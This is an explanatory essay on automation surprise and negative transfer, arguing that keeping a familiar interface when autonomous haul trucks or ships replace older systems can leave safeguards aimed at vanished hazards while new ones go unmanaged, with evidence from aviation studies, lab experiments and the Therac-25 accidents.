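# How a Familiar User Interface Can Hide Changed Risk When an Autonomous System Replaces an Older One

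## What automation surprise is, and how a familiar interface can cause it

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Most research on it comes from airline cockpits, but it can happen wherever a person supervises a machine that acts on its own. For example, it can happen when an organisation replaces an older system with an autonomous one but keeps the screens, commands and routines that its staff already know. The staff may then keep guarding against the old system's dangers but not the new system's.

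### A mine changes its trucks

An open-pit mine might replace its driven haul trucks with autonomous ones while the dispatcher stays in the same control room. The screen still shows the same truck symbols on the same haul roads, and the dispatcher uses the same command to send a truck to a loading point, but nobody is in the cab. A *common interface* consists of the screens, commands and visible behaviour that a new system shares with the one it replaces.

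The dispatcher also has a *mental model* of the trucks, a set of beliefs about what they do, when they fail and why. She built it over years working with drivers. If a truck slows on a ramp, she assumes the driver has seen a rock. If it drifts toward the edge of the road at four in the morning, she assumes the driver is falling asleep. The symbol on her screen still moves much as it did before, but neither explanation fits a truck without a driver.

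A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, such as a sleepy driver. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful, such as the mine's rule on working hours and rest breaks. Once the cabs are empty, that rule no longer protects anyone in them, and new hazards have arisen. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a report by Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists the failure modes that automation brings into mines, including software shortcomings, disrupted communications, sensor limitations, input errors and people entering the autonomous zone without permission.

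A system's *risk profile* is the list of ways it can cause harm, with the likelihood and severity of each. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the example, the risk profile has changed but the interface has not. A rest rule for absent drivers does not reduce the residual risk.

The dispatcher is hypothetical, but mines in Chile and Australia have used autonomous haul trucks commercially since 2008. By 2022 about 1,070 were at work worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, according to industry data cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. They expect automation to improve miners' safety and health overall, so the concern here is a change in the mix of hazards, which can occur even if the new trucks are no more dangerous than the old. In its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's mining regulator, the Department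 of Mines and Petroleum, warns that autonomous technology will change a working mine's safety systems. It asks operators to consider whether their work procedures are still suitable and their emergency procedures still adequate, and it asks system builders to tell operators about residual risks. Both sources support the claim that the risk profile changes, but neither gives evidence that an unchanged dispatch screen has misled anyone.

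### What counts as a surprise

The usual definition of an automation surprise comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, restate it as a situation in which the autoflight system surprises the crew by an action it takes or fails to take. An example of a failure to act is when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent.

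In the sequence that Woods and Sarter describe, the crew first misjudges what the automation will do, for example after a wrong input or a mode change that the system made by itself. The crew usually discovers the mistake from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from the displays, and by then there may be little time to recover. On their evidence, surprise is most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model is incomplete, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

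Incident reports are consistent with this account. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched 2012 reports in a US aviation safety database and found 234 in which automation had surprised an airline crew. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Pilots filed these reports because something seemed worth reporting, so the percentage applies to troublesome surprises and can't be generalized to all automation surprises.

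Landman (2017) defines surprise as a mismatch between new information and expectations, and distinguishes it from startle, which is a bodily reaction to an intense stimulus. Surprise can develop slowly and without alarm.

### Two causes, and how a common interface can produce both

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, the psychologist Robert Mauro identifies two main causes: an inadequate mental model and inadequate information about the state of the automation. Operators form expectations by feeding current information into a mental model, so if an expectation turns out wrong, either the model or the information was wrong.

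A common interface can leave a wrong model in place. The dispatcher's screen gives her no occasion to revise what she believes about trucks, so when one slows on a ramp she supplies the old explanation. The true one might be a weak positioning signal, which calls for a different response. (Psychologists call it negative transfer when habits from an earlier, similar task make performance on a new one worse.)

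A questionnaire study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, provides some indirect evidence for this. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working autoflight system had done something unexpected, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. In the scenario that pilots explained best, the aircraft overshoots the radio beam that marks the line of the runway because it approached the beam at too sharp an angle. A pilot flying by hand would face the same difficulty, and 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The share fell to 48% for a scenario in which the pilot selects a turn just after take-off but the aircraft flies straight ahead, because the automation holds the take-off track until a certain height. Manual flight has no such limit. The share was 49% for a scenario about a missed change of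 altitude, and 29% and 21% for two that depended on hidden calculations in the flight computer.

So pilots explained the machine well where it behaved like the flying they already knew. Neither flight experience nor experience with automation made a measurable difference. However, the scenarios also differed in complexity, which Mauro and colleagues give as the main reason for the decline. The study also did not involve replacing one system with another. It shows that working pilots have gaps in their mental models, but it does not show that a familiar interface keeps those gaps open.

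A shared interface can also leave out information. A screen made for trucks with drivers needs to show little about each truck's condition, since the driver deals with most of it. An autonomous truck has additional conditions to show, such as a degraded sensor or a stop while it waits for permission to move. If the mine keeps the old screen, some of these conditions may have no indicator, or several may share one.

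Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an accident near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. A Boeing 737-800 was approaching to land with a failed radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground, on the captain's side. The crew knew about the failure and could fly by hand without trouble, but they did not realise that the faulty readings were also going to the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. The autothrottle gave too little thrust for the approach, and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit used the same annunciation for two autothrottle behaviours, and the crew would have expected one while the other was in effect. Because the accident did not involve replacing one system with another, it supports only the narrower point that a familiar signal can conceal an unfamiliar state.

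The two causes need different remedies, so Mauro rejects a single cure for all surprises. Training can correct an operator's wrong model, but it cannot add a missing state to the screen. A better display helps only if the operator knows what the new indication means. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) describes the same division in process plants, where a human operator and an automatic controller may observe different values, or may observe the same value and interpret it differently.

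Designers sometimes have little choice but to use a common interface. When Woods and Sarter asked why cockpit automation was not easier to work with, designers cited constraints including cost, time pressure, regulation and compatibility with the previous design.

### One person's lapse, or a joint system making sense of events

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure an automation surprise is. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two accounts and tests them against pilots' experience.

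The complacency account comes from a 2010 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. In this account, an operator trusts a reliable system too much, pays it less attention and loses awareness of the situation. Every uneventful day strengthens the habit, though a single contrary experience may reduce trust considerably. The account depends on a standard of proper attention that the operator has failed to meet, so the fault lies in one person's awareness.

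Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field set out the sensemaking account in 2016. On this view, a crew continually fits what it observes into a frame, its current understanding of events. The crew may not notice cues that don't fit until the mismatch grows too large, and surprise is the moment when it sees that its frame has failed. The crew and aircraft form one joint system, and surprise is an ordinary part of working in it.

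An interface shared by the old and new trucks could do harm under either account. If the mechanism is complacency, the dispatcher trusts the new trucks because the old ones were reliable. If it is sensemaking, the familiar screen gives her a frame for interpreting events, and events have to differ greatly from that frame before she questions it. The choice between accounts matters more for the remedy, since the complacency account favors making operators more vigilant, while the sensemaking account favors changing the interface and procedures and giving operators practice with ambiguous situations.

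De Boer and Dekker compared the accounts using a questionnaire that 200 Dutch airline pilots had completed. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and slightly over half were captains. Of the 200, 180 reported that the automation had made them ask something like "What is it doing now?", and they described the last time it happened.

| Question | Complacency account predicts | Sensemaking account predicts | Pilots' answers |
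|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the system fall afterwards? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered the surprise? | A warning system or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% a warning system; 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, lost awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation in its context | System malfunction in 63% of events; over-trust in 38 cases; lost awareness in 25 |

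De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking account fits better on all three questions. The answers on trust are their best evidence, and those on discovery are weaker because pilots can report only the surprises they learned about and may better remember the ones they caught themselves. In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed, air traffic control noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of the cases where the aircraft had strayed from its course.

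Conclusions about causes depend heavily on how the pilots' answers are interpreted. The pilots reported a "system malfunction" in nearly two-thirds of the events. De Boer and Dekker read this as poor understanding of the system, because certified aircraft systems seldom malfunction. They may well be right, but the pilots did not say this. The percentages also have different bases. The paper gives the 38 mentions of over-trust as 12%, their share of all 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 events, the base for the malfunction figure, they are 21%. Dekker had also argued in print against complacency as an explanation since at least 2004. The survey is evidence for the sensemaking account, but it does not settle the dispute.

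The questionnaire is more useful for estimating how often surprises happen and how much harm they do. *Automation surprise*, the first report on it, by de Boer and Hurts, found that pilots experienced about three surprises a year each. In 90% of the events the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and one pilot (0.5%) reported damage to the aircraft. At three surprises a year, a tenth of them with some undesired effect, each pilot would have roughly one reportable event every three years. These estimates rely on volunteers' memories, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to respond.

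The rate of harm may not be as low in other workplaces. Woods and Sarter attribute the low rate partly to expert crews, who usually catch a problem before it grows, and partly to the number of things that must go wrong together. A lone dispatcher with forty trucks on the screen has less of that protection. The survey also does not show what part similar interfaces play, since it did not compare pilots who had just moved to a similar-looking system with pilots who had not.

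### Automation bias and mode confusion

Automation surprise is easy to confuse with *automation bias*, which is over-reliance on a system's output, as when an operator accepts a recommendation without checking it. Automation bias can persist for years without any surprise if the output happens to be right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that automation bias becomes more likely when an organisation's policies and goals do not match, and advises organisations to update their policies as technologies change.

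*Mode confusion* is a mistake about which of a system's modes is active. It is a common cause of automation surprise, though some authors use the two terms for the same class of problems.

### From familiar cues to a surprise

In the mine, familiar cues on the screen would lead the dispatcher and her supervisors to keep the procedures they wrote for driven trucks. The mine's rest rules and fatigue checks would still guard against driver fatigue, which is no longer a hazard in trucks without drivers. Nobody would write a procedure for a truck that loses its data link, so that hazard would go unmanaged. If a truck lost its link one night and stopped on a blind bend, the dispatcher would be surprised because she had never seen a truck do this.

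No known study measures this whole chain. The cockpit research mainly covers its last step, and the mining documents mainly cover the change in hazards that makes the old procedures a poor fit. A mine may be able to stop the chain early and keep the old screen safely if it reviews its hazards before the first autonomous shift and rewrites its procedures to match.

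## Why familiar cues bring back old habits

When the dispatcher sees a truck slow on a ramp and assumes the driver has spotted a rock, she is using a *schema*, a stored pattern that links a familiar situation to a familiar response. Schemas help experienced operators respond quickly and usually correctly. They cause errors when a situation looks like an old one but works differently.

### How a schema forms

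In her first weeks at the mine, the dispatcher might have radioed every driver who slowed down. The cause was nearly always a rock or a rut, and the truck soon picked up speed, so she learned to wait. Each time waiting worked, she linked it more strongly with the slowing symbol. After a few years she waits without thinking about rocks or drivers, and can give her attention to the other trucks.

The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review chapter on training, describes a formal model of this process by the psychologist John Anderson. In the model, a skill consists of rules, each with a condition and an action. When the condition matches what the person has in mind, the rule "fires" and the action follows. Each firing strengthens the rule, and if several rules match at once, the stronger and more specific ones are more likely to fire. A learner driver can state the rules, such as pressing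 the clutch with the left foot before moving the gear stick, but with practice they become an automatic procedure that the driver can no longer inspect.

A rule in this model needs a complete match before it fires. In *Errors in Skilled Performance*, a report on experiments he ran with Michael Gardner in 1993, Woltz argues that heavy practice relaxes this requirement, so that a partial match is enough to set off a very strong rule. He calls such a rule "strong-but-wrong" when it fires in a situation that needs a different rule.

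Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents. An empirical study of negative transfer*, explain this looseness as a way of saving effort. Checking every detail of a situation before acting would be slow and tiring, so people accept a good enough fit. As a result, they tend to apply familiar solutions to new problems.

A practised response can persist even when its cue no longer matters. *Practice effects vs. transfer effects in the Simon task* (2020) describes experiments in which people first practised pressing the right-hand key for a signal on the left and the left-hand key for a signal on the right. They then did a task in which the signal's position was irrelevant. People normally respond faster in that task when the signal and the correct key are on the same side. After the earlier practice, this advantage disappeared or reversed, apparently because the practised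 link was still active.

### Fast errors that go unnoticed

Woltz tested the idea of a partial match with a number puzzle. Participants reduced a four-digit number to a single digit by working from left to right with four rules:

- Two identical digits become that digit.
- Two digits that differ by two become the digit between them.
- Two consecutive digits become the next digit in the series.
- Any other pair becomes its second digit.

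For example, 9687 becomes 7, because 9 and 6 give 6, then 6 and 8 give 7, and 7 and 7 give 7. Each puzzle needs a sequence of three rules. Participants practised some of the possible sequences and were later given all of them. In the later stage, they could press the space bar to retake any puzzle they thought they had got wrong, so Woltz could separate the errors they noticed from those they missed.

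In one study, 38 students practised for 55 blocks of 24 puzzles, and another 34 practised for 15 blocks. Every new sequence started with the same two rules as a practised sequence. The students with more practice made unnoticed errors on about 10% of the new sequences. The rate was between 4% and 6% for the other students and for the practised sequences. The students with more practice made unnoticed errors as quickly as they gave correct answers, while those with less practice were much slower on the puzzles they got wrong without noticing.

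Practice could even make people worse at new sequences than they were before training. On a simpler version of the puzzle, Air Force recruits made errors on 10% of new sequences when training began and 20% after training. In a study of 667 recruits, those who had practised more made more errors on new sequences than those who had practised less.

However, it is not clear that the resemblance between old and new sequences made errors more frequent. In a follow-up with 49 students, half of the new sequences began with two familiar rules and half began with an unfamiliar pair. The students made about as many errors on both kinds, but they made unnoticed errors as fast as they gave correct answers only when the beginning was familiar. They were also about a quarter of a second faster per puzzle with these sequences. So the resemblance removed the hesitation that might have alerted them to a mistake.

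The students also had little insight into what they had learned. After 24 students had practised for 45 blocks, Woltz asked them whether each puzzle used a sequence of rules they had practised. They were right 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. An operator may therefore be unable to list the habits that a new system will disturb, although working life gives more chances for reflection than a number puzzle does.

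Later work changed the explanation more than the findings. Gardner, Woltz and Bell (2002), in *Representation of memory for order of mental operations in cognitive tasks*, found that a chain in which each step calls up the next fit the errors better than the single fused rule Woltz had proposed. In a correlational study, Gardner, Gyll and Woltz (2000) traced similar errors mainly to difficulty moving attention away from familiar or expected operations. If attention is the problem, knowing about a change may not help an operator much unless something reminds them of it at the right moment.

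### A death at a steelworks

Besnard and Cacitti began their research with a 1990 accident that killed an operator at a steelworks. The steelworks had eleven wire-drawing machines, and on one of them the open and closed positions of a button were the reverse of those on the other ten. The operators knew about this difference, but nothing on the machine marked it. The suspected cause of the accident was that the operator used the button in the way that was correct on the other machines.

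From cases like this, Besnard and Cacitti derive three conditions for negative transfer. The operator must have *experience* with an earlier system. The new system must resemble it in what the operator sees and handles (*surface similarity*), but work or fail differently (*structural difference*). The structural difference need not be visible.

All three conditions were present at the steelworks, and removing any of them should remove the problem. A new employee has no habit to carry over. A machine that looks different from the others doesn't cue the habit. If all the machines work the same way, the old habit is the correct one.

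*Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) lists ten papers, from fields including aviation, linguistics and business, that connect negative transfer with the combination of a similar surface and a different structure. For example, a pilot may carry habits from one aircraft type to another that has a similar cockpit but slightly different procedures.

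A single accident cannot show what the operator was thinking, because tiredness or a simple slip could have caused the same wrong movement. Besnard and Cacitti therefore recreated the suspected error in an experiment.

### The experiment and its missing group

The experimenters recruited 20 students, who first completed 108 training cycles without error on one interface. Some then continued with an interface that looked the same but had two keys swapped. The others moved to an on-screen interface that was visibly different. The experimenters told the students about the change, just as the steelworks operators had known about the button.

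| Measure | Same appearance, swapped keys | Visibly different interface | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean errors | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Mean errors carried over from the old interface | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Time taken | No difference | No difference | – |

The second row matters most for the theory of negative transfer. Students with swapped keys more often repeated actions that had been correct on the old interface, as the theory predicts. If the new interface had simply been harder to use, their errors should have been of many kinds.

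The equal times also help to rule out the possibility that the visibly different interface merely made people more cautious, since caution should have slowed them down. With only 20 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in speed.

Besides the small sample, the comparison is weak because the group with the visibly different interface also switched to a different input device. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of how the interface looked from that of how people operated it. A new device might prevent old key presses just because people's fingers no longer rest on the old keys.

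The experiment also had no group that kept the original interface, so we cannot tell how many errors the students would have made if nothing had changed. The results support the conclusion that "similar but swapped" is worse than "clearly different", but they do not show that a clearly different interface is as safe as keeping the original.

The study also can't show how much the warning helped, since everyone received it. The two groups still differed despite the warning. Besnard and Cacitti base design advice on this result, but deciding whether to preserve a familiar interface also requires the missing comparison.

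Two later experiments partly provide it by measuring the same people before and after a change. Kershaw (2006), in *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks*, asked 102 students to type word lists for an hour a day on four days. On the first day they used a normal keyboard. For the other three, Kershaw swapped R with O and F with Y. On the first day with the swapped keys, the students took about one second longer to type an affected letter correctly than on the normal keyboard. On the third day they were still about 0.4 seconds slower.

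Skilled and unskilled typists lost about the same amount of time, but skilled typists were more likely to press the key where the letter used to be. This agrees with Woltz's finding that practice increases such errors. It also suggests that results after 108 training cycles may understate the problem for operators with years of experience, although nobody has tested the steelworks task on them.

In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues (2020) invented a keyboard so that existing typing habits would not affect the results. Participants selected pictures, such as a hat or a rabbit, from a grid of 18 on a tablet. After ten minutes of practice, two groups of 18 people switched to a grid on which either four or eight of the pictures had changed places. People were on average 0.24 seconds slower to select a picture that had moved. The changes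 also slowed them by 0.07 seconds on pictures that had not moved.

The changes did not measurably increase errors. Raissi and colleagues had expected more errors, and suggest that the task required so much attention that people kept checking the grid. They expect more errors in everyday work, where people think about their message rather than the keyboard. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

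A third group in the experiment never used a changed grid and rested while the others did, so it can serve as a comparison for people returning to the original grid but not for people starting on a changed one. Those who returned to the original were slower at first than the rested group. When they switched away and back a second time, the slowdown was smaller. Regular switching may therefore teach people to avoid confusing two similar systems, although the steelworks also had both kinds of machine and the accident still happened.

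### How common is negative transfer?

Some psychologists doubt that negative transfer is common enough to worry about. In a 2000 article, Woltz, Gardner and Bell wrote that convincing demonstrations of it had been infrequent in research on skill learning. Pennings and colleagues quote this remark and attribute a very similar one to Singley and Anderson's book *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They cite page 602 for the second remark, but the book's index begins on page 293. The 2000 article does have a page 602, so both remarks may come from there.

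Kershaw also reports Singley and Anderson's doubts, describing a dispute in which they held that earlier knowledge does not interfere when a task changes, while Woltz and colleagues held that it does. So Woltz and colleagues believed the effect was real, although they agreed that good demonstrations of it were scarce.

The case for doubt comes largely from 1980s studies of text editors. In *The transfer of text-editing skill*, Singley and Anderson (1985) taught people with no computer experience to use one or two line editors, which handle text one line at a time, and then a full-screen editor. Practice with the earlier editors reduced the time, keystrokes and remaining errors on the later ones. In another study, which the National Academies chapter describes, they wrote 107 rules that could reproduce editing in three programs. The more rules two programs shared, the more people benefited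 from learning one before the other.

Experience with one interface can still help people learn a similar one when the commands conflict. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) used two nearly identical editors that differed in command order. One required the user to name the action before the object, and the other required the object first. A model based on shared rules predicted how long people would need to learn the editors, and it also accounts for large positive transfer between similar editors.

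More recent experiments have found harm in some tasks and none in others. *Learned Manipulation at Unconstrained Contacts Does Not Transfer across Hands* (2014) includes a clear case of harm. People learned to grip an object with an off-centre weight so that it did not roll. After a rotation moved the weight to the opposite side, they at first applied the correcting force in the wrong direction. By the fourth attempt the direction was right, but the force was less than a sixth of what they needed. The baseline was a control group that had rested instead of practising the opposite grip.

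*Effective Part-Task Training as Evidence of Distinct Adaptive Processes* (2013) found that practice with a normal lever did not slow people down when they switched to one that reversed their movements. They took 4.6 to 5.0 seconds per movement when they first used the reversed lever, compared with 5.4 seconds for people who started with it, so the earlier practice may have helped.

The direction of the change can matter too. In *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training* (2023), practice recalling the positions of circles in reverse order hurt later training on the same task with letters, but practice with letters did not hurt later training with circles.

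Training on one task can also help and harm performance on another at the same time. *Neural correlates of transfer of learning in motor coordination tasks* (2024) describes people who trained on a coordination task and then did a version with its parts reversed. They did worse on the reversed version than a control group, which is negative transfer, but better than on their first attempt at it, before the training. With only one of these comparisons, the training would have appeared either purely harmful or purely helpful.

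In 1985, John Annett and John Sparrow gave the best reply to the doubters. As Pennings and colleagues summarise it, transfer between two very similar tasks is mostly positive, but it can still be negative for a crucial element. Total learning time is a poor measure of that risk. Suppose a familiar interface helps an operator get 50 actions right that would otherwise have gone wrong, but causes one new error. The operator does much better on average, but that average is a poor guide to safety if the new error opens a machine that should stay closed.

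The reply explains how the text-editor studies can be consistent with the steelworks accident. It doesn't show how often crucial elements fail, and there is little evidence on that. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen studies specifically on negative transfer, mostly done in laboratories, so they interviewed ten training experts to learn more.

### From wrong keys to outdated precautions

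These experiments measured wrong or slow responses to an interface whose controls had changed. But when an old and a new system share an interface, every command may still be correct, as it is for the dispatcher, and the only change may be in how the trucks fail.

The evidence partly applies to this case. Woltz's participants made their mistakes in a series of mental steps, so strong-but-wrong habits can affect thinking as well as physical actions. The dispatcher's case also meets Besnard and Cacitti's conditions: she is experienced, the screen looks like the old one, and the empty cab makes the situation structurally different. Her habit of waiting is therefore likely to return when a driverless truck slows.

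How long the habit would last is less certain. A typist who presses the wrong key can see the wrong letter at once, and the people in Kershaw's study improved over three days. The dispatcher may get no such feedback, because most trucks that slow down will start moving again whatever she does. Each uneventful wait would then strengthen a habit that is no longer safe. This follows from the theory, but none of these experiments tested people who received so little feedback.

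The evidence is weakest for the mine's written procedures. A rule about drivers' rest breaks stays in the manual whether or not anyone has a schema. A familiar screen might explain why nobody reopens the manual, but so might a tight schedule or a belief that removing a safety rule is risky. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give two groups of experienced dispatchers the same autonomous trucks, one group with the old screen and the other with a new design, and ask both to revise the mine's procedures. If familiarity is responsible, the group with the old screen should keep more outdated precautions and miss more new hazards.

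## How the risk changes while the old safeguards stay

Anyone reviewing the mine's manual after the driverless trucks arrive has to decide whether the hazard behind each precaution still exists. A replacement can remove a hazard, move it, leave it unchanged or create a new one, and each case needs a different decision about safeguards.

### Gone, moved, unchanged and new hazards

A hazard disappears when the new system no longer includes its cause or the people it threatened. For example, when a truck breaks down on a US highway, the driver has to walk along the road to set out warning triangles. Waabi, which develops autonomous trucks, called this "extremely dangerous" in comments to the US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, according to the agency's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). If the truck has no driver, nobody has to take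 that walk, so a reflective vest in the cab no longer protects anyone.

Hazards that move are easier to miss because the place where people used to look for them has become safer. Driver fatigue is an example. In July 2026, six converted haul trucks began working day shifts without drivers at a gold mine in Western Australia. EACON, which converted the trucks, announced in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) that the day shifts were also preparing the site team for night work. So some people will still have to stay alert at night, though not in a cab. A tired driver endangers one truck and whatever is near it, whereas a tired dispatcher might miss an alarm from any truck in the fleet. The mine should keep its rest rule but apply it to the control room.

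The hazard may also change form as it moves. *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023) cites a study of ferry operators who had received an automated navigation system. The operators felt they had become backups who pressed buttons, and reported boredom and complacency. A limit on working hours may do little about boredom, which can set in early in a shift.

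Some hazards are unchanged. A tyre can burst whether or not anyone is driving, and a ship's generator can fail with or without a crew. But the same failure can do more harm if the absent driver or crew was part of the safeguard.

IBM's Mayflower Autonomous Ship crossed the Atlantic in June 2022 to collect ocean data. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) reports that a failed metal coupling on the generator ended the ship's first attempt, and that the successful crossing had an electrical power fault. A team monitoring the ship from shore caught both problems before they became catastrophic, but it could not send anyone below to make repairs.

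Panter, a former US Navy officer, and Falcone, a serving one, argue that a crew also prevents many failures that are never recorded. Sailors hear an odd noise from a diesel engine or notice water in the oil while the reading is still within limits. They clean water intakes clogged by sea life and push loose cables back into place. Panter and Falcone therefore expect an uncrewed ship to deteriorate faster than a crewed one with equally good equipment. Their argument rests on engineering experience, and two attempted crossings are too few to give a failure rate.

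People can also deal with events that no designer foresaw. Feary and Roth recall that when the 2011 tsunami cut all power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, the written procedures no longer applied, and the operators used car batteries to run the sensors.

The new system creates hazards of its own. On an uncrewed ship, computers monitor the generators and the cooling, but unlike a sailor with a torch, they depend on that power and cooling to run. Panter and Falcone warn that a small fault could therefore disable the equipment that should report it.

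A new system can also create a hazard through its interaction with the people around it. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev airliner collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. As Feary and Roth describe it, an automatic collision-avoidance system gave one crew an instruction, and almost immediately an air traffic controller gave a different one. The crew followed the controller, whose information was wrong. The procedures for using the system were ambiguous. Before aircraft carried these systems, a crew could not receive such conflicting instructions, so nobody needed a rule for choosing between them.

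How a hazard is classified depends on how precisely the mine describes it. If the mine lists only "breakdown", the entry will look unchanged after the drivers leave. If it lists "breakdown, which the driver notices and reports", the reviewer can see that part of the safeguard has gone. So the mine should record each hazard along with who or what controls it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

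A small calculation shows how a mine can become more dangerous overall even though its new trucks are safer. All the numbers are invented.

Let *L* be the expected loss from a hazard before any safeguards, and *e* the units of effort that the mine spends on that hazard. Suppose each unit of effort prevents 6 units of loss, until no loss remains. The residual risk is then the sum over all hazards of

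max(0, *L* − 6*e*).

The "max" is there because effort can't prevent more loss than a hazard would cause. Once that loss is down to zero, further effort on the hazard is wasted.

The mine has 10 units of safety effort. With driven trucks, it devotes 5 to fatigue, 3 to junctions and 2 to brakes. Autonomous trucks eliminate the loss from fatigue and reduce the loss at junctions, but they add new risks from blocked sensors and errors in the digital map.

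| Hazard | Driven trucks: loss | Old effort | Residual risk | Autonomous trucks: loss | Residual risk with old effort | New effort | Residual risk with new effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver fatigue | 50 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Junctions | 30 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Brakes | 20 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Blocked sensors | – | 0 | – | 25 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Map errors | – | 0 | – | 15 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
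| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **40** | **70** | **48** | **10** | **10** |

Before safeguards, the autonomous trucks are safer, with an expected loss of 70 instead of 100. But if the mine allocates its safeguard effort as before, the residual risk rises from 40 to 48. About 6.3 of the 10 units of effort are wasted: all 5 assigned to fatigue, and about 1.3 of the 3 assigned to junctions, which now need only about 1.7.

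If the mine reallocates the same 10 units, the residual risk falls from 48 to 10. If it moves only the 5 fatigue units to sensors, the risk still falls to 23.

The mine's managers could easily miss the problem. An audit that covered only the three hazards in the old manual would correctly find that their residual risk had fallen from 40 to 8, and the managers might well conclude that the old safeguards were working better than ever.

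With the old effort, the residual risk is 8 from brakes plus the full loss of 40 from the two new hazards. In this model, neglecting the new hazards always misses a chance to reduce risk, but it makes the mine more dangerous than before only if they come to more than 32. Below that, the mine would be safer even with an outdated manual.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

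- **Diminishing returns.** The first brake inspection of the week probably finds more faults than the fifth. Reallocating effort would then gain less than the table suggests, or more if the old hazards already received too much.
- **Shared safeguards.** A fatigue check might also be the only time a supervisor talks to the night shift, so cancelling it could weaken control of other hazards.
- **Safeguards that cause harm.** Setting out a warning triangle protects other motorists but exposes the driver.
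- **Combined failures.** The model adds up the hazards as if they were independent. A blocked sensor may matter little until the truck reaches a junction that is wrong on the map.
- **Very large losses.** Feary and Roth cite an argument by Mauro and Barshi that some catastrophes are out of proportion to the neat steps of a risk scale. A single expected-loss figure has the same weakness.

The least realistic assumption is that the mine knows all five hazards and their sizes. It has years of data on fatigue and brakes, but may never have seen a map error. Feary and Roth advise analysts to search widely for sources of risk and not to screen them out early. While the new hazards are uncertain, the mine would also be wise not to assign all its effort based on the first estimate.

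### Why the effort stays where it was

A mine may leave its effort unchanged for reasons other than a familiar screen. Vatn and colleagues interviewed 14 people with expertise in design, from industries such as oil and gas, shipping and aviation. The interviewees said that companies add new technology piece by piece without reconsidering the existing design. Designers are reluctant to change a design that already works because they fear making it less safe. One interviewee said that adding a support system was "much easier than touching what is already in operation", but that the addition then competed with everything already there.

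This reluctance is reasonable for any single safeguard. If a manager removes a rule and someone dies, the connection is obvious, but nobody gets blamed for a rule that does nothing. The harm appears only when useless safeguards take up time and money needed to address a new hazard. The interviews describe equipment and displays more than written precautions, and they don't measure how common the practice is.

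### The Therac-25: the hazard stayed but the safeguard went

The maker of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, made the opposite mistake by removing a safeguard that the new machine still needed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses. Patients died or suffered serious injuries.

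The manufacturer, AECL, had earlier made the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both had computer control but could also run without it, and both kept the usual hardware protections. These included interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state. One such state is having the treatment beam on while the mirror that staff use to line up a patient with a visible light is in place. The instrument that measures the beam is then out of position.

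AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the company decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks. Software checks performed much of their function instead.

AECL's programmers based the Therac-25 software on the Therac-6 package and also used some routines from the Therac-20. The company's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of the Therac-20 routines. Their use became known only after someone found that the Therac-20 had a bug related to one of the Therac-25 accidents.

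On the Therac-20, however, the bug had not hurt anyone. According to the website BTW Media, the fault, which involved editing the treatment settings, could blow a fuse or trip a breaker, but independent protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. The staff would have seen it as a minor electrical problem.

The older machine's long record without overdoses showed that the software and the protective circuits were safe together, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the software was safe on its own. Nobody could tell from the injury record how often the circuits had saved a patient. In terms of the haul-truck formula, the expected loss *L* from the software fault was there all along, but AECL cut the effort *e* that had kept the fault from doing harm.

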